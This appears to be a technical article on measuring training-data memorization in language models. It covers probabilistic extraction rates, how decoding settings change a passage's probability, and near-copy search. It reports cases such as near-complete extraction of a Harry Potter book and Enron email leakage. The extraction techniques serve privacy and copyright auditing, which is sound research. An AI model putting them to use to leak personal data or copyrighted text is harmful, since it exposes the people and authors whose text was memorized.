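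| Required chance of at least one copy (p) | Tries needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 |
| 50% | about 17 |
| 99.9% | about 169 |

All three rows correspond to the same minimum generation probability, about 4%. About 1.3% of the emails have a generation probability at least that high, which happens to be the share that greedy decoding reproduces. Larger models need fewer tries to pass their own greedy rates. At p = 90%, Pythia 1B needs about 150 tries and Pythia 12B about 40.

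The greedy rate is therefore too low for an attacker who can try hundreds of times and needs only one success. But it can be too high for an ordinary user, because the (n, p) rate is close to zero when the user has fewer than ten tries and the test requires near-certain success.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher (n, p) rate at every budget when p was the same. A developer who compared only greedy rates would wrongly conclude that GPT-Neo was safer for users who sample.

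In a separate test on phone numbers repeated in the Pile, both rates rose with the number of repetitions, and so did the gap between them. Greedy decoding can therefore understate the risk most for text that appears most often in a model's training data.

#### Are the extra passages memorized?

With enough tries, a model might produce a suffix by chance. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues calculated the same rates for 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. At p = 90% and 500,000 tries, the model could produce 0.3% of the unseen suffixes, compared with 4.4% of the Enron ones. At p = 10% and a very large number of tries, the rates were under 1% for the unseen suffixes and over 5% for the Enron ones.

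Memorization is therefore the best explanation for most of the Enron passages, even when the number of tries allowed is far more than most users could make. The comparison is imperfect because messages in a spam-filtering dataset may be harder or easier to predict than Enron's office mail. It also doesn't justify treating the whole 9.04% as memorized, because that maximum includes passages that would take far more than 500,000 tries to generate. Setting a threshold for claiming memorization requires more closely matched controls.

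#### Do the results hold up?

Cooper and colleagues reran the calculation for the two smaller Pythia models on the same 10,000 sequences and got exactly the same rates. They also found that the original code had left out a token that marks the start of a text. Adding it changed the results for Pythia 1B only slightly, with the greedy rate going from 0.76% to 0.74% and the maximum from 5.27% to 5.52%.

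A new sample of emails made more difference. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Meta that includes the (n, p) calculation. Melis and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on their own sample of 10,000 Enron emails and got a greedy rate of 4.5%, compared with the original 3.07%. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Melis and colleagues warn that results depend on how the tester cleans and selects the emails, and that the original paper doesn't fully describe these steps. Small differences between studies that use the Enron emails may therefore come more from data preparation than from the models.

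The gap between greedy and probabilistic rates also appears in a model newer than Pythia. In their 2026 paper on near-copies, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly, while at least 1.42% had a generation probability of 0.1% or more.

The definition also extends to diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of each suffix token at the step where the model fills it in. The formula for n stays the same.

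### Measuring a whole book

Cooper and colleagues took the 200 books in their study from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The 14 open-weight models date from 2023 and 2024. All were base models, which continue a text, rather than chatbots.

The researchers picked half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The results therefore don't provide an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

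#### Sliding windows

In one study, researchers took the first 100 tokens of a book, split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the suffix when given the prefix, using top-k sampling with k = 40. They then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 271,000 characters, gave roughly 27,000 windows.

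The windows overlap because people outside the developer usually don't know where the training process split the book, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another. In early trials, starting a window every ten characters found almost as much extractable text as starting one at every character, with a tenth of the computation. Measuring the steps in characters also allows the same place in a book to be compared across models that tokenize text differently. The full set of experiments took 394 days of GPU time.

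To combine the windows into a map of a book, Cooper and colleagues gave each character the highest probability of any suffix that contained it. They also summarised the book in one number, its extraction coverage, which is the share of characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen minimum. They checked the lowest minimum they used, 0.1%, against text that the models could not have memorized.

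Coverage is a generous measure because it counts a character if even one suffix containing it succeeds. A 50-token suffix is usually 150 to 200 characters long, so each character falls inside 15 to 20 different suffixes. Coverage of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the windows succeeded, or that a random passage has a 50% chance of being generated.

#### Books and models that stood out

Llama 3.1 70B (2024) had the highest coverage on more of the books than any other model. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 reached the 0.1% minimum with this model, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. Much of the book also passed far stricter minimums:

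| Model | Coverage of *Harry Potter* at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

Pythia's training data also included Books3, so a model does not necessarily memorize the books it was trained on. Newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of similar size.

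*1984* was another extreme case. In Llama 3.1 70B, suffixes with a probability of at least 25% covered 54% of the book. For *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, coverage at the 0.1% minimum was 49% in the same model, but about 4% in DeepSeek v1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size.

Most books had less than 2% coverage, even in Llama 3.1 70B. At a minimum of 1%, *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits against Meta, had less than 0.4% coverage in each of the three models in the table. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, because evidence about one author's book may be irrelevant to another's.

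#### From windows to a continuous copy

Every window starts with 50 tokens of the real book, so a user rebuilding a book this way would need to have at least half of its text already to write the prompts. A suffix with a probability of 0.1% would also take about 1,000 tries on average, and nothing in the answers would show which one was correct.

High probabilities for separate windows also do not determine the probability of one long copy. Suppose 20 consecutive suffixes, about two pages of text, each have a probability of 50%. If the model generated each suffix from only the 50 tokens before it, the chance of producing all 20 correctly would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The real chance could be much higher, because the prefix grows with each correct suffix, and longer prefixes tend to raise the probability of memorized text.

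Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce *Harry Potter* continuously. They started it with only the first few words of the opening chapter and used beam search instead of sampling. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as the prompt. It tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

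This result shows that someone can extract *Harry Potter* by supplying only its first few words. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because beam search always returns the same text for the same settings, and the researchers chose those settings after trying a handful. They also describe the book as an extreme case among those they tested.

Low coverage is weaker evidence that a model has not memorized a book than high coverage is that it has. Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with the standard 50-token prefixes, but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The calculation also counts only exact copies, so small differences in punctuation or spelling can hide a memorized passage.

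Teacher forcing also does not measure how often users send prompts that lead to the passage, so it is not enough on its own to predict how many copies a service will produce.

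## How decoding settings change the probability

Decoding settings can change a passage's probability by many orders of magnitude without any change to the model. Suppose that at each step of a 50-token passage, the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.6 and two other tokens 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the passage has a probability of 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹².

### Temperature

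Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so the true token's probability is 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the same calculation with square roots gives the true token a probability of 0.47.

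These modest changes in each token's probability compound over a passage. The 50-token passage has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 0.5 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ at T = 2, so it is nearly 100 billion times as likely at the lower temperature.

The effect of a high temperature also depends on how many other tokens share the remaining probability. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.99. If one other token has the remaining 0.01, the true token's probability falls to 0.91 at T = 2. If 100 other tokens share the 0.01 equally, it falls to 0.50. A tester therefore needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, not just the probabilities of the passage's own tokens, to convert a result from one temperature to another.

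### When the true token ranks second

Lowering the temperature always raises the probability of the top-ranked token and eventually lowers that of every other token. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to 49 of the 50 tokens in a passage and 0.3 to the remaining one, while giving an alternative token 0.6 at that position. The passage has a 30% probability at T = 1, 20% at T = 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding.

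The table compares this passage with the original example and with a mixture of the two.

| Decoding policy | 50 tokens at 0.6 | 49 tokens at 0.6, one at 0.3 | 49 certain tokens, one at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 33% |
| T = 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 30% |
| T = 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 20% |
| T = 0.2 | 21% | 0.7% | 3% |
| T = 0.1 | 95% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

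The best temperature for extraction differs for each passage. The first passage is easiest to extract with greedy decoding. For the second, the best temperature is about 0.18, because cooling makes 49 tokens more likely and one less likely. The third is easiest to extract at a temperature of 1 or above.

A second-ranked token cannot have a probability above 50%, because the top-ranked token is at least as likely. A passage containing one such token therefore has a probability of at most 50% at any temperature, and two such tokens lower the limit to 25%.

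Hayes and colleagues show how this happens in the passage that Pythia 12B reproduces 16.2% of the time with top-k sampling. The model gives the highest probability to each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but only the second-highest to the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different token there and continues with different text. If it had picked the true token, it would have completed the suffix, because the model ranks all the remaining tokens first.

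In another of their examples, the prefix is the opening of a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. With greedy decoding, the model writes that he competed at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games and repeats the wrong year in the list of categories, but the rest of its output matches the article. With top-k sampling, it produces the correct text about 9% of the time.

### Why truncation can produce an exact zero

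Top-k and top-p sampling truncate the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens. In the running example, top-2 sampling keeps the tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, so the true token's probability rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The probability of the 50-token passage rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 200 times its value without truncation. Top-p sampling at p = 0.9 gives the same result here because the two leading tokens' probabilities add up to 0.9.

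If the true token is instead the one with probability 0.1, both policies discard it, so the passage has a probability of exactly zero, no matter how high a probability the model gives the other 49 tokens.

One example in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) is a web page in the training data that misspells the name of Mariano Rajoy, a former Spanish prime minister, as "Rahoy". With top-k sampling, the model has a 97% probability of writing the correct spelling and no chance of writing the misspelling. Sampling without truncation could still produce the misspelling, so the zero does not prove that the model has no trace of it.

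Such zeros are common. In Hayes and colleagues' Enron test, top-k sampling ruled out nine in ten suffixes, and top-p sampling at p = 0.9 ruled out nearly as many.

Raising k can increase a passage's probability by including a true token that a smaller k excluded, or decrease it by adding only competing tokens. This is why Hayes and colleagues found no strict ordering of extraction rates by k, and the same reasoning applies to top-p.

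The order in which software applies temperature and truncation can also change the probability. Cooper and colleagues apply temperature first and then top-k. Reversing these steps makes no difference, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. With top-p, the order can make a large difference. In the running example, at T = 2 and p = 0.9, applying temperature first keeps all three tokens and gives the true one a probability of 0.47. Truncating first keeps only two and gives it 0.59. Over 50 such tokens, truncating first makes the probability of the whole sequence about 45,000 times as high.

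### What experiments found

Hayes and colleagues varied the decoding settings for Pythia 2.8B on the same Enron emails. With top-2 sampling, the model had at least a 10% chance of producing the suffix in a single try for about 1.5% of the emails, slightly above the greedy rate of 1.3%. The rates for k = 40 and k = 80 were below the greedy rate. With enough tries, though, the larger values of k extracted the most. Top-p and temperature showed similar patterns. A less random setting therefore favours passages the model already reproduces easily, while a more random one extracts more passages if the user tries many times.

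Tiwari and Suh calculated the probability of each passage for Llama and OPT models under several decoding policies, including top-k, top-p and sampling without truncation. They found that the usual extraction rate understates leakage by a factor of up to 2.14 when models sample.

Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating the same phrase, so a low extraction rate could reflect broken output instead of an absence of memorization. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes this repetition in the 70-billion-parameter version. The model's developers therefore repeated their memorization test with top-p sampling at p = 0.9 and T = 1, using 500-token suffixes from Project Gutenberg books. They found that their protection against verbatim copying held under both greedy decoding and sampling.

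Raising the temperature makes a model's answers to requests for forbidden content less consistent, but doesn't necessarily make harmful answers more common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. An automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, the label changed between the five runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where the rate was 3.0%.

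Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent answers that don't help with the request. Token ranking may also explain part of the result. If the first word of a refusal ranks second, the model complies every time under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses under sampling. If it ranks first, the model refuses every time under greedy decoding but sometimes complies under sampling. The overall effect of temperature then depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains.

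Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this definition, 89.3% of the copyright requests and 22% of the hacking requests were unstable.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in one or more at each step, in an order that can vary. So the number of steps and the order are also decoding settings.

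When the model fills two blanks in the same step, it picks each token independently of the other. Suppose a two-word gap should contain "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 50%. If the model fills both blanks at once, "New York" has a 25% probability, and "New Angeles" is just as likely. If it fills them one at a time, "New York" has a 50% probability.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* proves that splitting generation into more steps never lowers the probability of an exact copy, assuming that the order of the tokens stays the same and that more correct context never makes a true token less likely. The researchers also trained LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, on the Enron emails and gave it 3,000 prompts that each led up to an email address. When the model filled each gap in one step, 9 addresses had at least a 50% chance of appearing within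 10,000 tries, compared with 179 when it filled one token per step.

Because the order is random, one pass through the model doesn't give the passage's overall probability, unlike with a left-to-right model. The researchers instead estimate it by averaging over many randomly drawn patterns of blanks. For 200 passages, averages over 1,024 patterns agreed closely with how often the passages appeared in 100,000 generated answers. The at-least-once formula works with the averaged probability as long as each try draws a new order.

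Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested the effect of order more directly, also with LLaDA-8B and Enron email addresses. Filling the blanks in order of the model's confidence, highest first, recovered markedly more addresses than filling them in random order. Filling short blocks from left to right recovered fewer. Temperature made little difference below 1. Reports of results for diffusion models should therefore include the number of steps, the block size and the rule for choosing positions, as well as the temperature.

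### Prompts, penalties and filters

A passage can have a different probability in a product than in a test, even if the temperature and truncation settings match. Many services put a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, before the user's message. The model treats it as part of the prompt, so it can change every later probability. Chat templates have the same effect, so a tester who wants to know what users see has to include the full prompt.

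Some services also use a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. This makes long exact copies less likely, because ordinary prose constantly repeats words such as "the". Subtracting 0.5 from the true token's logit in the running example lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.48. If 20 of the 50 tokens are repeats and the alternatives to them are not, the passage becomes about 100 times less likely. The tester can include the penalty in the exact calculation, because the known text determines which tokens have appeared at each step.

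*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that other parts of a deployed system also affect whether memorized text appears in its outputs. For instance, an output filter may block every exact copy of a passage but let through a version with a few words changed.

### Variation at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same request under greedy decoding, even though it should give the same answer every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that model evaluations commonly rely on this consistency. When Larsen ran each request five times at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

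The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078.

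Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* says that a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same calculation on the same data. But servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Because of rounding, a different order can change the result, so the answer to one request can depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve this because the seed controls only the sampler's random draws.

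These small differences change a greedy answer when the two most likely tokens have similar probabilities. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points in another. Once the answers differ by one token, the rest of the text can diverge. A passage where the top two tokens are this close can therefore pass the greedy test on one machine and fail it on another.

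Rounding also affects the exact calculation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The result should therefore be fairly stable for a strongly memorized passage, whose tokens mostly have probabilities near 1. Errors can accumulate in a passage with more mid-range probabilities. If every token probability in a 50-token passage were 2% too high, the product would be 2.7 times its correct value, although errors in different directions would partly cancel out.

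Testers can reduce the problem by using 32-bit arithmetic, which removed nearly all of the variation in Yuan and colleagues' tests but needs more memory and computation. They can also use software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. But a test meant to estimate what a live service does should keep that service's arithmetic and batching.

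### Reporting a rate over several settings

Testers can reuse the same logits for every temperature and truncation setting, so a useful report lists a separate rate for each setting, including greedy decoding, plain sampling at T = 1 and the product's default. It also lists rates for several numbers of queries, since the setting that extracts the most text in one query may not extract the most in 1,000.

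To get one figure for a service whose users choose their own settings, the tester should average the probabilities, weighted by how often people use each setting. Averaging the settings themselves can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 90% of requests use T = 1 and 10% use T = 0.2. The passage with 50 tokens at probability 0.6 then has an average probability of about 2%, nearly all of it from the low-temperature requests. At the average temperature of 0.92, its probability would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

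An attacker may be able to choose the best setting for each passage, so the tester can report each passage's highest probability across settings as a worst case. This worst case applies only if the attacker knows which setting to use. An attacker who doesn't know has to divide the query budget among several settings. With m tries at each setting s, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − Π(1 − p_s)ᵐ, where p_s is the passage's probability at that setting.

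Other researchers also need the full configuration to reproduce a rate. Larsen's paper, a good example, lists the software versions, graphics processor, batch size, temperatures, random seeds, truncation settings and maximum answer length, and states that the models used their default chat templates with no system prompt. A complete list would add the numerical precision, any repetition penalty or output filter, and the order in which the software applies temperature and top-p.

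## Counting near-copies

An exact match fails if the model changes a single comma. Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 70B had a 77.7% chance of writing one passage with only the spacing after a dash changed ("money— that" and "money—that"), but less than a 0.1% chance of writing the exact text. An exact test with a 0.1% minimum would record the passage as not extractable, though most readers would see no difference between the two versions.

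To count near-copies, a tester chooses a distance measure and a limit, ε, on how far an output can be from the true suffix. The probability of a near-copy is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs within that limit.

### Too many variants to score

Hamming distance is the number of positions where two sequences have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into the other. The two can differ greatly when a model omits a token. If it skips the first token of a 50-token suffix and copies the rest, each copied token appears one place early, so the Hamming distance is close to 50. The Levenshtein distance is at most 2, for one deletion at the start and one insertion at the end.

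Even a small limit allows a huge number of sequences. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position in a 50-token passage has 31,999 possible wrong tokens, so there are about 1.6 million ways to change one token. There are 1,225 ways to choose two positions and 31,999² ways to fill them, for a total of about 1.25 trillion sequences. Scoring them all at a million per second would take two weeks for a single passage. Levenshtein distance allows even more sequences at the same limit.

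Nearly all of these variants, such as those that replace "the" with "jazz", have negligible probability, so the problem is to find the few that don't.

### Estimating the total by sampling

The simplest method is to draw many answers from the prefix and calculate the share that fall within the limit. This gives the right result on average but takes many answers when near-copies are rare. For a true probability p and M answers, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is √(p(1 − p)/M). When p is small, keeping the standard error to a tenth of p requires about 100/p answers. Estimating a near-copy probability of 0.1% with that precision therefore takes about 100,000 answers.

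Cooper and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 7B for a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that the model nearly copies about 1% of the time. After 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to over 10%. Sampling works well for passages that the model reproduces often. If half of all answers are near-copies, 100 answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%.

### Searching for the likely variants

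Cooper and colleagues' alternative, decoding-constrained beam search, looks for the most probable continuations directly. They mostly used top-k sampling with k = 40 and a beam of 20, meaning that the program keeps 20 partial continuations at a time:

1. Run the model on the prefix, rescale the probabilities of the 40 most likely next tokens so that they sum to one, and keep the 20 most likely tokens.
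2. Run the model on each of the 20 partial continuations and extend each with its own 40 most likely next tokens. This gives 800 candidates.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability so far by the rescaled probability of its new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates, leaving out any that have already ended.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last token, where the program keeps all 800 candidates.
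6. Add up the probabilities of the candidates that are within ε edits of the true suffix.

Ordinary beam search uses the model's unmodified probabilities. This version rescales them so that each candidate's score is the exact probability that top-k sampling would produce that continuation. The 800 candidates are all different, so the sum in step 6 counts nothing twice. The sum is a lower bound on the total near-copy probability because the search may miss some near-copies.

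Llama 1 13B reproduces one *Gatsby* passage exactly 14.3% of the time. Including the near-copies found by the search raises the total to at least 71.6%. For the Llama 2 7B passage, the lower bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, which is encouraging but checks only one passage.

#### Why the search finds most of the probability

If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.1%, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. At most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 50% or less. The other 41 or more must each be the model's first choice, because each has a probability above 50%. Such a continuation is likely to stay near the top of the ranking throughout the search.

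The search always keeps a continuation whose probability stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%, at every step. To push it out of the beam, 20 others would need to be at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than one. The search may drop a continuation that falls below 4.8%, and most extractable passages have no single continuation above that level. A low result can therefore mean that the model spreads its probability over many variants that the search dropped.

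#### Pruning by distance

The basic search can waste places in the beam on candidates that already differ too much from the target. A second version drops a candidate as soon as no ending could bring it within the limit.

With Hamming distance, the program keeps a running count of mismatches and drops a partial continuation when the count exceeds ε, because later tokens cannot lower it. Levenshtein distance is harder to track because a later insertion or deletion can realign the text. The program therefore compares each partial continuation with openings of the true suffix of several lengths, and drops it only if every distance exceeds ε.

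Pruning needs no extra runs of the model, and the search can stop early if no candidates remain. Pruning usually raises the lower bound, but it can reduce it if a newly admitted candidate displaces a better one and then diverges from the target. Cooper and colleagues constructed an example of this but did not see pruning lower the bound in their experiments.

#### What it costs

The table gives the compute, in token evaluations, for one passage with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. A token evaluation means running the model on one token.

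| Method | Token evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scoring | 100 | Probability of the exact suffix |
| Beam search with a beam of 20 | 1,030 | Lower bound on the near-copy probability |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of seeing a near-copy, if its probability is 0.1% |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | Estimate with a 10% relative error, at the same probability |

The beam search takes as much compute as drawing 20 samples. If a near-copy has a probability of 0.1%, 20 samples would have only a 2% chance of containing it. In practice, the beam search is more than ten times slower than exact scoring, which processes the whole passage in parallel.

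### How much exact matching misses

In their OLMo 2 test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues also allowed up to five Levenshtein edits in the 50-token suffix. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |
| Exact scoring, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.61% | Not feasible |

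Counting near-copies raises the rate from 1.61%, measured by exact scoring, to 2.57%, an increase of about 60%. The real increase could be larger, because 2.57% is a lower bound. The paper's headline comparison gives an increase of about 80% because it starts from the beam search's rate of 1.42%, which leaves out 19 passages that exact scoring found.

The greedy test with five edits allowed finds about as many passages as exact scoring does. This is an easy improvement for developers who already run the greedy test, but it doesn't show how often the model emits each passage.

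The other main experiment used *The Great Gatsby*, which Cooper and colleagues split into 13,390 overlapping windows. With near-copies included, 240 windows were extractable from Llama 2 7B and 4,324 from Llama 2 70B. Exact matching would have missed 76 of these for the 7B model and 1,606 for the 70B model.

Of those 1,606 windows, 1,289 had a recorded probability of zero for the exact text, which can happen with top-k sampling. But across all 1,606, the probability of a near-copy averaged 8.6% and reached 86.3%. Sending each window's prefix to the model once would produce about 138 near-copies on average, but fewer than two exact copies. Many of the near-copies would repeat the same lines, because the windows start 20 characters apart.

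Exact matching also understates the risk for passages it does detect. Of all the windows in the book, including those with no extractable text, 12.7% had a probability at least 10 percentage points higher when near-copies were counted.

No fixed multiplier can correct an exact-match rate for the near-copies it omits, because the exact text's share of the near-copy probability varies with the model and the text. For the typical extractable *Gatsby* window, that share was about 28% in Llama 2 7B and much smaller in the 70B model. On Wikipedia, it was only 0.03% in the smallest OLMo 2 model and rose slightly with model size.

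Many of the *Gatsby* differences were in spelling and punctuation, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that Llama may have trained on several editions of the novel. In that case, some of the "near-copies" could be exact copies of an edition the tester did not use.

### Choosing a distance and a limit

Hayes and colleagues define (ε, n, p)-discoverable extraction, which extends the (n, p) definition to any output within distance ε of the true suffix. The tester chooses the distance measure and ε. The formula for the number of tries stays the same, with the near-copy probability in place of the exact one. In the Llama 1 13B example, a 95% chance of getting the exact suffix takes 20 tries, but a 95% chance of getting a version within five edits takes at most three.

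The right limit depends on the harm. One wrong digit makes a stolen phone number useless, so an exact match is usually the right test for numbers and passwords. A page of a novel with a few altered words is still recognisably the same page. Even in prose, though, a small edit can change a fact. When Pythia 12B wrote that the Japanese handball player competed in 1984 instead of 1988, its output was five token edits out of 50, or 10%, away from the true suffix. It would still count as a near-copy under Cooper and colleagues' limit.

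Measuring in characters instead of tokens can also change the result. In another of Hayes and colleagues' examples, Pythia 12B copies a Wikipedia article about a sea snail until it reaches a section heading, where it writes "Description" instead of "Distribution". The greedy output differs from the true suffix by 12% in tokens and 9.8% in characters, so with a 10% limit it counts as a near-copy only when measured in characters.

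When the output length is fixed at 50 tokens, an extra token inserted early pushes the last true token out of the comparison. The insertion then counts as two edits, so a limit of five edits allows at most two such insertions.

Hayes and colleagues also mention measures such as BLEU, a score based on how many short phrases two texts share. The basic beam search works with any of these because the tester measures distance only after the search. The pruned version needs a suitable token-level distance and a limit chosen in advance. Cooper and colleagues recommend running it once with a limit of five Levenshtein edits, since the tester can then get results for smaller limits from the same run with little loss.

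Allowing more edits makes accidental matches more likely, so any control text has to be tested with the same edit limit. Cooper and colleagues ran the five-edit test on 5,000 Wikipedia articles created after OLMo 2's training data was collected. The test flagged five articles across the three model sizes, and the researchers traced all five matches to older text or standard wording reused across Wikipedia.

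### Partly memorized text

Edit distance can make a passage look less memorized than it is, because one wrong token can change the tokens that follow. For the passage that Pythia 12B reproduces 16.2% of the time, the model ranks all but one of the 50 true tokens first, but its greedy output is about eight edits from the true suffix.

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), propose a measure that avoids this problem. They use teacher forcing to count how many of the n suffix tokens the model fails to rank first. They call this number k, which is unrelated to the k in top-k sampling. The passage above has k = 1 and n = 50. If k is zero, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly.

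They tested Pythia 6.9B on 1,000 passages from each of seven parts of its training data, using the last 10 tokens as the suffix. On average, the model ranked every suffix token first in 10.5% of passages and missed only one or two in another 18.7%. Complete matches were most common in computer code, at over 40%. Larger models had lower average values of k.

Chen and Shokri describe the remaining 89.5% of passages as partly memorized, but this label is too broad because it covers every passage with at least one miss, even those where the model missed most of the tokens. The paper also gives no comparison with text the model has never seen. Larger models predict unseen text better too, so the fall in k as models get larger is not clear evidence of more memorization.

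k also does not measure how badly the model missed. A passage with k = 1 could have a probability of almost 50% if the true token was a close second, or almost zero if it ranked far down. Depending on the type of text, 72% to 82% of the true tokens that did not rank first were still in the model's top 20.

Chen and Shokri also tried to extract these passages with their own method, which makes a single attempt at each one. Across model sizes, it recovered at most 9.1% of the passages with one miss and under 1% of those with two, averaged over the seven types of text. Taking 10 samples per passage did not recover significantly more.

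## Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives arithmetic as an example, because a model that can add will answer a sum correctly whether or not the sum was in its training data.

A model may also reproduce text because the prompt contains it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. It repeated 70.1% of these openings exactly. It also repeated 70.6% of the openings of 3,000 articles that were too new to be in the training data. Someone who ran only the first test could mistake 70.1% for an extraction rate, but the model was just copying the prompt.

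The same problem affects a method that other researchers proposed as a serious test. It searches for an unusual prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a slightly relaxed version with Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found a 22-token prompt, containing several words of the target text, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but passing this test is not good evidence that it did.

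### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to run the same procedure on matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model cannot have memorized. Earlier researchers made such comparisons informally, as Hayes and colleagues did with unseen emails. The conformal test turns the comparison into a rule with a known false-positive rate, which is how often it flags text that was not in the training data. It has five steps:

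1. Fix the model, decoding policy, prompts and scoring method, and choose a target false-positive rate, α. The score is usually the generation probability.
2. Collect N controls in the same way as the passages under test, with the same source, format and length.
3. Score the controls and the tested passages identically.
4. Calculate a p-value for each tested passage: p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
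5. Flag the passage as memorized if p is no greater than α.

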